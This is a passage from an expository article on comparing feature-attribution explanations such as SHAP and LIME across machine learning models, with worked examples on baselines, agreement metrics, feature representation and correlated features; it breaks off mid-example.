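# Comparing explanations across machine learning models, and what explanations depend on

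## What does it mean to compare the explanations of two models?

A machine learning model is a function that takes a description of something, such as a loan applicant or a photograph, and returns a number or a label. The quantities in the description are its features, such as an applicant's age, income and debt, the words in a text, or the pixels in an image. The set of features that describes every input is the feature space. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Model hyperparameters are choices that have to be made before training, such as how many layers a neural network has or how large each adjustment is. Training usually also uses random numbers, so two runs with the same data and hyperparameters can produce different models.

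Many models that predict well are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people usually turn to explainers, which are methods that take a trained model and produce an account of its outputs. Most often the account is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. Two widely used explainers of this kind are SHAP, described below, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near a single input. An explainer has its own settings, such as how many samples it draws, and changing them does not change the model.

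A bank that replaces its credit model may want to know whether the new one turns applicants down for the same reasons as the old one. It could run an explainer on both models and check whether the numbers match. However, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) write in *Representational Difference Explanations* that existing explanation methods struggle to support comparisons between models. Much of the difficulty is that the numbers depend on more than the model, as even a very small model can show.

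### Splitting one prediction into contributions

The model $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$ predicts 5 for the input $(1, 2)$. How much of the 5 comes from each feature depends on the baseline, which is the reference input, or set of inputs, against which the explainer measures contributions. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, the output starts at 0, and moving $x_1$ from 0 to 1 adds 3 while moving $x_2$ from 0 to 2 adds 2. With the baseline $(1, 1)$, the same model's output starts at 4, and the remaining 1 comes entirely from $x_2$.

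Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common baselines: all zeros, the average input, samples from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions of this sort. For linear models, the calculation is simple whatever the baseline. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, give a feature's contribution as its weight times its difference from its average, $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, provided the features are independent.

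Interactions between features complicate this. Let a second model be $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_1x_2$, which also outputs 5 at $(1, 2)$ and 0 at $(0, 0)$. Move $x_1$ first and it adds 1, after which $x_2$ adds 4. Move $x_2$ first and it adds nothing, after which $x_1$ adds the whole 5. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, settles the matter by averaging over all orders:

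$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set of features that does not include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. For $g$ the four outputs are $v(\varnothing) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = 1$, $v(\{2\}) = 0$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 5$, so

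$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(5-0) = 3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(5-1) = 2.$$

The contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the output at the baseline, as Shapley values always do. The two models have the same prediction and the same contributions at this input, but they are different functions, since at $(1, 0)$ the output of $f$ is 3 and that of $g$ is 1. Matching attributions at one input are therefore weak evidence that two models work alike. Comparing attributions at more inputs helps. At $(2, 1)$, for example, the contributions are 6 and 1 for $f$, and 4 and 2 for $g$.

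Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three reasonable properties. Their result doesn't determine how to define $v(S)$, which depends on what it means for a feature to be absent. An absent feature can be replaced with a single baseline value or averaged over many plausible values. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found that different definitions of absence give very different attributions, and they argue that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless. Calculating Shapley values exactly also requires $2^{d-1}$ subsets for each of $d$ features, or more than half a million per feature when there are 20 features, so general-purpose SHAP methods estimate the values from samples.

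The explanations so far are of single predictions. People also use the word "importance" for summaries of a whole model, which measure something different. One common way to summarize a model is to shuffle a feature's values across the dataset and record how much the model's error grows. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary equally in the data, this method gives $x_1$ much higher importance than $x_2$ for the model $f$. That doesn't conflict with $x_2$ contributing 4 and $x_1$ only 3 at the input $(1, 4)$ with the zero baseline, because those contributions describe only one prediction.

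### Four comparisons

LIME's simple model, fitted directly to $x_1$ and $x_2$, recovers the slopes of $f$, 3 and 1, at every input. The Shapley values at $(1, 4)$ are 3 and 4, so the two explainers give different top features for the same model. Both are correct, because a slope is a rate of change and a Shapley value is a total change from the baseline. Practitioners seem aware of this difference. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 24 of whom said that the raw values from different explainers are not directly comparable. They looked at the top features, their order and their signs instead.

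A difference between explainers can also mean that one of them is wrong about the model. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it correctly describes what the model's output depends on. Faithfulness is hard to test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the features that an explanation singles out and checks whether the prediction stays about the same. Another deletes those features and checks whether the prediction changes substantially. Consider a model that outputs the larger of its two features, at the input $(1, 1)$, with removed features set to zero. An explanation that singles out $x_1$ alone passes the keeping test perfectly and fails the deleting test completely, because the output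 is still 1 in both tests.

One explainer can give different explanations of the same model when its settings change. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant whom a classifier rejects with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while a rerun ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest. Only the random sampling inside the explainer differs between the runs. A difference caused by the explainer's settings carries no information about the model. It may be sampling noise, but if the two runs use different baselines, they estimate different quantities, and taking more samples will not make them agree.

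The bank wants to compare two models using the same explainer. A difference in their attributions may mean that the models rely on different features, but noise has to be separated out first. Hwang and colleagues do this with two random seeds. They retrain the model while holding the explainer fixed, then rerun the explainer while holding the model fixed. If rerunning the explainer alone varies the attributions as much as retraining does, a difference between two models' attributions is weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

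Even a real gap need not be a fault in either model. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained seven kinds of model on a public dataset of loan histories, and their average accuracies all fell between 70% and 74%. Shuffling an external risk score raised the error of boosted trees by 18% and that of logistic regression by 2%. Shuffling the share of revolving credit in use raised the error of logistic regression by 23% and left that of an additive risk model unchanged. The statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect, after a film that shows four views of the same murder. The Rashomon set of a task contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin $\epsilon$ of the best:

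$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{M : L(M) \le L(M^*) + \epsilon\}$$

where $L$ is the error and $M^*$ the best model of the class under study. Membership concerns error over the whole dataset, so two members can still disagree about a particular person. A clean comparison of reasons has to stick to inputs on which the predictions match. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, gives the case of a defendant whom two models both rate as high-risk. For the tree-based model the main factor is prior convictions, at 38%. For the logistic regression it is age, at 42%.

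The two explanations can differ without either being bad. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, points out that different architectures may learn distinct and equally valid rationales, so high or low agreement between models does not by itself indicate the quality of their explanations. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) interpret agreement between attributions only as agreement about which features are associated with a prediction. They make no causal claim about the models' internal workings, and the pair $f$ and $g$ shows why that caution is right.

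In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept an income classifier and its explainer fixed and changed only how they recorded age. They divided ages into twelve ranges and replaced each person's exact age with the median for their range. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth, and its weight fell from 0.99 to 0.37. Because the model is the same, the drop does not mean that the model itself depends less on age. But *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that replacing a value with its range's representative changes the input the classifier receives, so some of the drop may be a response to the altered data.

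### Measuring agreement

Whichever comparison is at issue, someone has to decide how alike two attributions are. By convention the size of a contribution stands for importance and its sign for direction, so most measures rank features by absolute value. Krishna and colleagues turned what their interviewees looked for into a set of measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if its sign is also the same in both. Rank correlation compares the full orderings, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). In Spearman's version, with $n$ features and no ties, it is

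$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$.

These measures can point in opposite directions. Suppose three models give an applicant the same score, 3 points above the baseline, with these contributions:

| Feature | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +5 | −4 | +5 |
| Debt | −4 | +5 | −3 |
| Savings | +3 | +1 | +4 |
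| Age | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Years in job | +1 | +3 | −1 |

Whether B or C is closer to A depends on the measure and on $k$. Income and debt are the top two features in both A and B, so B's feature agreement with A at $k = 2$ is 1. C's top two are income and savings, so its feature agreement with A is 0.5. But income and debt have opposite signs in A and B, so B's sign agreement with A is 0, while C's is 0.5. Rank correlation with A is also higher for C (0.9) than for B (0.5). At $k = 3$, C has the higher feature agreement too, with 1 to B's two thirds.

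The choice of $k$ also matters when reading published figures. In one analysis, Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement could not have fallen below 0.6, however much the explainers disagreed.

Rank correlation also has limitations. Swapping the first and second features lowers the correlation exactly as much as swapping the last two, as *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) points out, although a rejected applicant would care far more about the first swap. The correlation also depends on how signs are treated. Ranking the contributions of A and B from most positive to most negative, instead of by absolute size, changes their correlation from 0.5 to −0.7. Thackshanaramana counts a disagreement as substantial when the correlation is below 0.5, on the ground that practitioners and regulators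 work with rankings. A and B would therefore disagree substantially when ranked by signed value, but not when ranked by absolute size, which puts them exactly at the threshold.

One can also compare explanations by the distance between their two lists of numbers instead of by their rankings. Hwang and colleagues tried both in their SHAP reruns, comparing each result with a reference level from randomly generated explanations. On a large credit dataset, the share of comparisons in which the distance exceeded its reference rounded to 0% for three ways of sampling the baseline. For overlap among the top three features, between 10% and 65% of the same comparisons exceeded their reference, depending on the model and the sampling method. When several features carry nearly equal weight, a tiny change in the numbers can reorder them. The numbers can also change substantially with little reordering.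 In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, grouping a feature's values into ranges materially changed the SHAP values for a large majority of inputs but barely changed the importance rankings.

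## Why does an explanation depend on how the features are represented?

Grouping values into ranges is only one way to rewrite a model's inputs. Take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$ again, with the input $(1, 2)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, and describe the input by the sum and the difference of its two features:

$$u = x_1 + x_2, \qquad v = x_1 - x_2$$

Since $x_1 = (u+v)/2$ and $x_2 = (u-v)/2$, the function becomes $2u + v$. The input is now $(3, -1)$, the baseline is still $(0, 0)$ and the prediction is still 5. But the contributions change from 3 and 2 to 6 and −1.

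Both lists are correct. A contribution describes what happens when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, and the two descriptions hold different features fixed. Raising $x_1$ by 1 with $x_2$ fixed adds 3 to the output, while raising $u$ by 1 with $v$ fixed raises both $x_1$ and $x_2$ by a half, which adds 2. Every entry in one list measures a different quantity from every entry in the other, so comparing them entry by entry makes no sense.

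For a linear model, the first list can be converted into the second, because the contributions and the input together reveal the slopes. This conversion doesn't work in general, because the two lists depend on the model's outputs at different points. The Shapley values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ depend on the outputs at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,2)$. Those for $u$ and $v$ depend on the outputs at $(0,0)$, $(1.5,1.5)$, $(-0.5,0.5)$ and $(1,2)$, in the original coordinates. Changing the model's output only at $(1.5,1.5)$ would therefore change the second list but not the first. Whether two features interact also depends on the coordinates. The model $g = x_1 + 2x_1x_2$ has an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$, but in the new coordinates it is $(u+u^2)/2 + (v-v^2)/2$, which has no interaction between $u$ and $v$.

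Some changes to how features are represented don't affect the explanation. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove that Shapley values stay the same when each feature separately goes through a smooth, reversible function, such as a conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. This result applies to one function written in two ways, but retraining on the converted data will usually produce a different model. The result also doesn't extend to every explainer. A slope per degree Celsius is 1.8 times the slope per degree Fahrenheit, and *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) found that multiplying each slope by the input value gives different heatmaps when the inputs shift by a constant.

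### Splitting one feature into several

An explanation also depends on the number of features. Suppose a model approves a loan (output 1) only if the applicant has both a steady income, A, and a verified address, B. If the baseline has neither, the output rises from 0 to 1 when the second of the two is added. Each is added second in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

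Suppose the bank instead stores the address as two columns, street and postcode. The model needs both, and the explainer masks them separately. The output rises only when the last of the three features is added, and each feature is last in a third of the orders. Income's attribution therefore falls to 1/3, and the address columns' attributions total 2/3. Every applicant gets the same decision as before, but the address now looks twice as important as income.

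One-hot encoding splits features in this way by replacing a category such as occupation with a yes-or-no column for each possible value. Practitioners commonly add up the columns' Shapley values to get the category's contribution. Amoukou and colleagues show that this is generally incorrect, because the extra columns change the credit given to every feature. They tested this sum on a simple predictor with one three-valued category and some numerical features. The category's contribution often had the wrong sign, and the errors were large for almost all of 1,000 new inputs.

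The remedy is to mask the address columns together as a single feature, which *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) calls a "super-feature". Income and address then get 1/2 each again. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) recommends the Owen value for anyone who also wants a score for each column. This version of the Shapley value counts only the orders in which a group's columns are next to each other, and it gives 1/2 to income and 1/4 to each address column.

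### Bins for age and categories for race

In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang and colleagues moved age from first place to fifth in one person's explanation by binning it. They also tested many other encodings on two sets of census survey data from Virginia. ACS Income covers 46,144 people with eight features, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. ACS Public Coverage covers 25,524 people with 16 features, and the task is to predict whether someone has public health insurance. Their classifier was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For age, they compared equal-width bins with bins that hold about equal numbers of people. For race, they considered six encodings, four with two categories and two with three.

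In their first experiments, they retrained the classifier for each encoding. Age became more important as the number of bins grew, and for some people its rank moved by as much as 20 places. A shift that large is possible with eight features because the ranking covers the one-hot columns. Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped by three to five places. These results are weaker evidence about explanations than they appear, because the model changed along with the encoding. A classifier given age in only three ranges can learn less from it, and a faithful explanation should reflect that.

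The later experiments are more informative because the model stayed fixed. The researchers trained it once, on exact ages, and changed only the data they gave the explainer. They imagined a lender that wants to hide its model's use of age from an auditor, who can run SHAP but only on data the lender has prepared. A search program tried 300 placements of the bin boundaries to push age as far down the ranking as possible. It was required to keep the contributions adding up to the model's original decision at least as often as they did with equal-width bins. The resulting bins mostly hid age better than equal-width bins did, and the contributions still matched the original decision for at least 88% of people. On Public Coverage, putting White and Black people in one category brought the importance of race close to zero.

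The trick works because SHAP measures a value against what is typical in the data. An age of 22 stands out in a dataset of adults, but "under 50" describes a large share of them, so it explains little about any one person. The race results need some caution because the researchers added up the SHAP values of the one-hot columns for race. By Amoukou and colleagues' argument, such totals are not comparable between encodings with different numbers of columns, so some of the drop may come from the addition.

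Binning also changes the input that a fixed model receives. For KernelSHAP, a general-purpose version of SHAP, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* proves that placing a binning step in front of the model is equivalent to explaining the unchanged model with binned ages for both the person and the background data. With three bins of equal counts, the model received an age of 67 for everyone between 44 and 90. Binning therefore loses information, unlike the switch to $u$ and $v$.

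That experiment used a random forest and 120 people. Depending on the bins, age's contribution typically changed 2.4 to 59 times as much as it did when the explainer was rerun. At most 5.8% of the predicted classes changed. The rankings barely changed. They were probably more stable than in the work of Hwang and colleagues because the bins were ordinary, not chosen to do harm, and because the rankings covered whole features instead of one-hot columns.

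### Models with different native features

The models discussed so far could have received the same features, but often models can't. A spam filter that counts words has one feature for each word in its vocabulary. A neural language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that have no names. Adding up the scores of an embedding's numbers gives a single score for the word. But if "not" occurs twice in a message, the filter has one feature for it and the language model has two. Merging the language model's two scores hides which "not" mattered.

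Images raise the same difficulty. A 224-by-224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, while an explainer such as LIME, which can use its own features, may score a few dozen regions. A region's score is not simply the sum of its pixels' scores. Blanking one pixel of a dog's eye barely changes a classifier's output, but blanking the whole eye may change it a lot. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats region size as the resolution of an explanation and draws a parallel with text. Finer units give more detail, but they also create more combinations than an explainer can test with a limited number of queries to the model.

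Language models also divide the same text differently. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into the pieces, or tokens, that a model reads. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a tokenizer that cuts "spending" into "sp" and "ending". Another model may read the word whole. Captum, a software library for attributions, lets users choose words, phrases or whole sentences as the units instead. According to *ICE* (2026), cutting words too finely dilutes each token's score. But this dilution doesn't determine how faithful an explanation is. For the model GPT-2, slope-based explanations scored 66% on a faithfulness test in Hindi, where the tokenizer inflated the text by a factor of 8.1, but only 15.8% in French, where the factor was 1.8.

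*ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses words as the common unit for comparing explanations across 239 language models. It computes slope-times-input scores for every token of 1,200 multiple-choice questions, divides each token's score evenly among its characters, and sums the character scores within each word. Summing is reasonable for this explainer because the total is the rate at which the output changes when all of a word's embeddings grow in proportion. Dividing the score evenly is only a convention. The method assigns a space's score to the word before it, so if a tokenizer treats " cat" as one token, including the space, the previous word receives a quarter of the token's score.

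The resulting profiles predicted whether two models had a documented relationship, such as one being a fine-tuned version of the other, with 87% accuracy, compared with 82% for the best alternative. This is good evidence that related models have similar profiles, but weaker evidence that a similar profile means two models produce their outputs in similar ways.

Kernel machines are an extreme case, since nobody ever writes out their feature space. Such a model predicts from a similarity score, or kernel, between a new input and its training examples. An example is

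$$k(x, z) = (x_1z_1 + x_2z_2)^2$$

This equals the result of computing the features $x_1^2$, $\sqrt2\,x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$ for both inputs, multiplying the matching features and adding the products, but the machine never computes the features themselves. The features $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$, $x_2x_1$ and $x_2^2$ give the same kernel, so even the number of features is a choice. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many features. In practice, people explain such models in terms of their original inputs. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) does this for one family of kernel models, using integrated gradients, an explainer that adds up the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

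### Which features can a user understand?

When several representations are available, one could choose the one that people understand best, which depends on who they are. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found that only 30 defined the term, often just as features chosen by a human. Drawing on their own experience in five fields, including child welfare and cybersecurity, they distinguish several properties. A readable feature uses words the user knows, unlike "x12". A human-worded feature is also phrased naturally, such as "gender: male" rather than "gender is male: true". An understandable feature refers to something in the world that the user can reason about, which rules out the logarithm of humidity for most people. A meaningful feature is one the user has reason to connect with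 the outcome. Users may also need to trace a value back to the raw data, or to recalculate it.

The child-welfare case shows why readable wording isn't enough. Screeners used a risk score from a linear model with over 400 features to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. Most of their confusion and distrust came from the features, even though people had written them in plain language. One expert saw that missing birth dates for both parents lowered the predicted risk and couldn't imagine why that would protect a child, even though the explanation may well have been faithful to the model.

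In *Pyreal*, Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) later showed 94 participants explanations of house-price and student-performance models, using either the model's own features or friendlier ones, such as a neighborhood in place of latitude and longitude. Among participants without real-estate experience, those who knew little about data rated the friendlier version more useful, at 3.06 out of 5 against 2.40. Those who knew more rated the version with the model's own features more useful, at 3.01 against 2.73. These ratings measure how useful people found the explanations, not how well they understood the models.

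Features that are easier to understand can also conceal things. The child-welfare screeners relied on age groups based on development, such as infant and toddler, and Zytek and colleagues recommend such bins over equal-width ones. But the imaginary lender also binned age. An auditor who sees only the binned version can't tell whether someone chose the bins to help users or to hide something.

### Correlated features

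Features often carry overlapping information, which makes it especially important how an explainer defines a missing feature. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, with an average of 0, and the model outputs $x_1$. At the input $(2, 2)$, an explainer can replace a missing $x_1$ with its average, ignoring $x_2$. Then $x_1$ gets an attribution of 2 and $x_2$ gets 0. The explainer can also fill in the value that $x_2$ implies, which is 2. Either feature alone then determines the output, so each gets 1, even though the model never uses $x_2$. Sarpong and Commey note that for perfectly correlated features the two approaches can differ by an arbitrary factor.

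Suppose the bank's old model outputs $x_1$ and its new model outputs $x_2$. The two models agree on every real applicant, but the first approach gives them opposite explanations and the second gives them identical ones. The bank therefore has to decide whether it wants to know which column a model reads or what information the model uses.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers what happens when a dataset gains an exact copy of a feature. Suppose the bank in the loan example stores the verified address twice, and the explainer fills in a missing copy from the other. Suppose also, for simplicity, that steady incomes and verified addresses are rare and unrelated, so that the average output is close to 0. Income now comes first in a third of the orders and completes the requirements in the rest, so its share rises to about 2/3, whereas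 splitting the address lowered it. The formula doesn't determine which columns count as separate features, so someone has to decide.

Partial overlap between features has similar effects. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and only $X_3$ influences the outcome directly. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two add no information about the outcome. But Shapley values average the extra variation each feature explains over all orders in which the features can be added, and here they are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. A feature can therefore have a positive Shapley value even if it is redundant given the others.

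It is harder to say how much this matters in practice. Cickovic and Serafino, in *Explainability in machine learning*, ran 500 simulations in which the outcome was a weighted sum of 50 features plus noise. They trained four kinds of model, applied four explanation methods including SHAP and LIME, and compared the resulting feature rankings with the true weights. When the features were independent, the rank correlations were close to 1. When the features were correlated, typically at only about 0.2, the median rank correlation fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 in most cases.

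The paper, by researchers at the Bank of England, concludes that the methods become unreliable. But the true weights describe how the data arose. If a model has learned to use a feature that is merely correlated with the real cause, even a perfect explainer will give a ranking that differs from the true one. The simulations therefore can't show whether a mismatch comes from the explanation method or from the model. The paper suggests, among other things, reporting contributions for groups of related features, such as those describing credit behavior. This avoids dividing contributions arbitrarily within a group, though someone still has to choose the groups.

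### Translating one representation into another

Some representations can be mapped into each other. Zytek and colleagues built Pyreal, the software behind their user study, to do this automatically. When a feature has only been rescaled, its contribution carries over unchanged, and a feature the model never received gets a contribution of 0. Pyreal adds up the contributions of one-hot columns, a shortcut that Amoukou and colleagues reject. Other mappings work in only one direction. If a model receives the total number of past abuse reports, its contribution can't in general be divided among physical, sexual and emotional abuse, and Pyreal stops the conversion in such cases.

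A more general solution is to run the explainer again in the new coordinates instead of converting a finished explanation. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) does this for models of signals such as heartbeats. A signal is a list of values over time, but one can also describe it as a sum of waves of different frequencies and convert back without loss. The method puts the conversion from frequencies to time values in front of the model and applies integrated gradients to the frequencies. The contributions still add up to the same change in output. For a model that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor, removing the 3% of frequencies with the highest scores changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, while removing the top 3% of time points changed it by 10. For this task, frequencies seem to explain the model better than time points, even though the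 model takes time points as input.

Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, trained a network on artificial signals that contained both a short distinctive shape and a steady wave. The explanation over time highlighted the shape, and the explanation over frequencies highlighted the wave. Hiding a few moments of the signal removes the shape but barely affects the wave, which runs throughout, so no conversion of the finished explanation over time would reveal the wave.

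They also offer a test for such cases, based on the uncertainty principle. If a signal has $N$ time points, $N_t$ of its values are not zero, and its frequency version has $N_f$ values that are not zero, then

$$N_t N_f \ge N$$

With 100 time points, an explanation concentrated on 5 moments can't be the counterpart of one concentrated on fewer than 20 frequencies, so two explanations that narrow must be about different things. The researchers use a version of this test that tolerates small values. The test is less informative with some explainers. LIME's explanations broke the limit for most signals, even those with only a shape or only a wave, which suggests the test was partly detecting LIME's own behavior.

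Rerunning the explainer requires access to the model and a smooth, reversible conversion. Bins, totals and most features learned from a network's internal activity don't allow such a conversion. Even when the conversion is exact, someone has to choose the coordinates, and Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice can produce an explanation that looks clean but misleads.

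## Can explanations that treat the model as a black box make models comparable?

One could explain every model in features that suit the reader, instead of translating one model's features into another's. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue for this in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, using the example of a company that has one model in use and several candidates to replace it. People can read a list of rules, a decision tree or the weights of a linear model directly, but it is hard to compare a rule with a branch or a weight, and a large neural network has no parts that people can read this way. A model-agnostic explainer uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it can describe all of these models with the same technique and the same features.

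Much of their case concerns flexibility. A model simple enough for people to read in full can't be very accurate at some tasks. Judging whether a sentence is positive, for example, takes a large vocabulary and some way of handling negation, which is too much for a short list of rules. If the explanation is separate from the model, the model can be as complicated as the task requires. The explanation can also suit its reader. Some users want only the evidence for a prediction, while others want to know what would change it. Users also differ in how much they will read. One found 41 rules overwhelming, while another worked through 29,050. A model that takes word embeddings as input can still be explained in words. Switching models also becomes easier, because the people who read the explanations don't have to learn a new format.

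Ribeiro and colleagues also name some drawbacks. If the law requires an exact explanation of a decision, an approximation from outside the model may be unacceptable. A flexible model may use a feature differently depending on the other features, so explanations for two inputs can seem to contradict each other.

### How LIME works

The same researchers introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME starts with two versions of an input. The first, $x$, is in the form the model receives, such as a series of word embeddings, and the second, $x'$, is simplified for the reader. For text, $x'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words are present, so "This is not bad" becomes $(1,1,1,1)$. For an image, each entry stands for a region.

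LIME then creates variations by switching some of the ones to zeros. Both the number of words it keeps and the choice of words are random. It turns each variation $z'$ back into an input $z$ that the model accepts, by deleting the missing words or graying out the missing regions, and records the model's output $f(z)$. Each variation gets a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original:

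$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The width $\sigma$ determines how fast the weight shrinks, and it is one of the settings that can change the explanation. Finally, LIME fits a simple model $g$ to the recorded outputs by solving

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

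where $G$ is the class of simple models allowed, usually linear ones. The fidelity term $\mathcal{L}$ is small when $g$ matches the model's outputs, especially for variations close to $x$. The complexity term $\Omega$ keeps $g$ readable. For text, it is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ words and infinite otherwise. The weights of the fitted $g$ are the explanation.

To test LIME, the researchers trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any input, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. They also applied LIME to a kernel machine, a model whose features are implicit. It classified posts as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training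 examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reader can see this problem without understanding kernels, and in experiments non-experts used such explanations to pick the better of two classifiers.

### "This is not bad"

The position paper applies LIME to two classifiers' predictions of whether "This is not bad" is positive. One classifier is a logistic regression on individual words, and the other is an LSTM (a neural network that processes a sequence step by step) trained on sentence embeddings. LIME's explanation of the LSTM gives both "not" and "bad" positive weights, although Ribeiro and colleagues point out that only the combination makes the prediction positive.

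A small example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose "This is" always stays in the sentence and LIME deletes only "not", "bad" or both:

| Words kept | Model's output | LIME's weight | Output of the fitted $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| "not" only | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| "bad" only | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The linear model with the smallest weighted error is

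$$g = 0.1 + 0.5\,[\text{not}] + 0.2\,[\text{bad}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. A reader would conclude that "bad" makes the sentence more positive. But adding "bad" to "This is" lowers the model's output from 0.5 to 0.1. Another classifier might simply compute $0.1 + 0.5\,[\text{not}] + 0.2\,[\text{bad}]$. LIME would give it exactly the same explanation, although it really does treat "bad" as praise.

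If the analyst adds the pair "not bad" as a third feature, the fit becomes exact, with weights of −0.1 for "not", −0.4 for "bad" and +0.9 for the pair, so both words change sign. For the classifier that adds up word weights, the pair gets a weight of 0 and nothing else changes. A vocabulary of single words suits a logistic regression fairly well, because each word has one fixed weight and always pushes the output in the same direction, but it suits the LSTM less well. The analyst chooses the vocabulary, and it is not part of either model.

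LIME can at least measure how well $g$ fits, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing this measure to the user. Anyone comparing two models should look at the fit for both. In the example, $g$ matches the additive model perfectly but is off by between 0.1 and 0.4 for the model with the interaction, so the explanation of the latter deserves less confidence even though the two explanations are identical. But a good fit doesn't always mean that the vocabulary is adequate. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, which the presence or absence of regions can't explain. If the output stays high whichever regions LIME grays out, a constant $g$ fits very well and reveals nothing about the color.

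### From LIME to KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP uses the same scheme with different weights. Lundberg and Lee observed that LIME's linear explanations and Shapley values have the same form,

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

with one number for each of $M$ simplified features. They proved that the regression yields the Shapley values if one drops the complexity term and weights each variation by

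$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features present. With four words, a variation that keeps one word or three words gets a weight of 1/4, and one that keeps two gets 1/8. The weight is infinite when all or none of the words are present, which forces $g$ to match the model exactly in those two cases. Unlike LIME, KernelSHAP gives a nearly empty sentence as much weight as a nearly complete one.

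For the model in the table, the Shapley values are 0.35 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad", so "bad" still looks mildly positive.

Consistency, one of the three properties that single out Shapley values, concerns two models. If adding income raises the new model's output by at least as much as it raises the old model's, whichever other features are present, then income's Shapley value can't be lower in the new model. LIME's weights don't guarantee this. But a higher Shapley value in the new model doesn't imply that adding income raises the output by at least as much as in the old model for every combination of the other features.

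### Inputs that never occur

LIME and KernelSHAP both depend on a model's outputs for altered inputs, many of which would not occur in real use. Two models can agree on every real input and still differ on the altered ones.

Suppose a bank's North and South branches offer only credit cards, its West branch offers only mortgages, and each branch has a third of the customers. Two models adjust customers' scores as follows:

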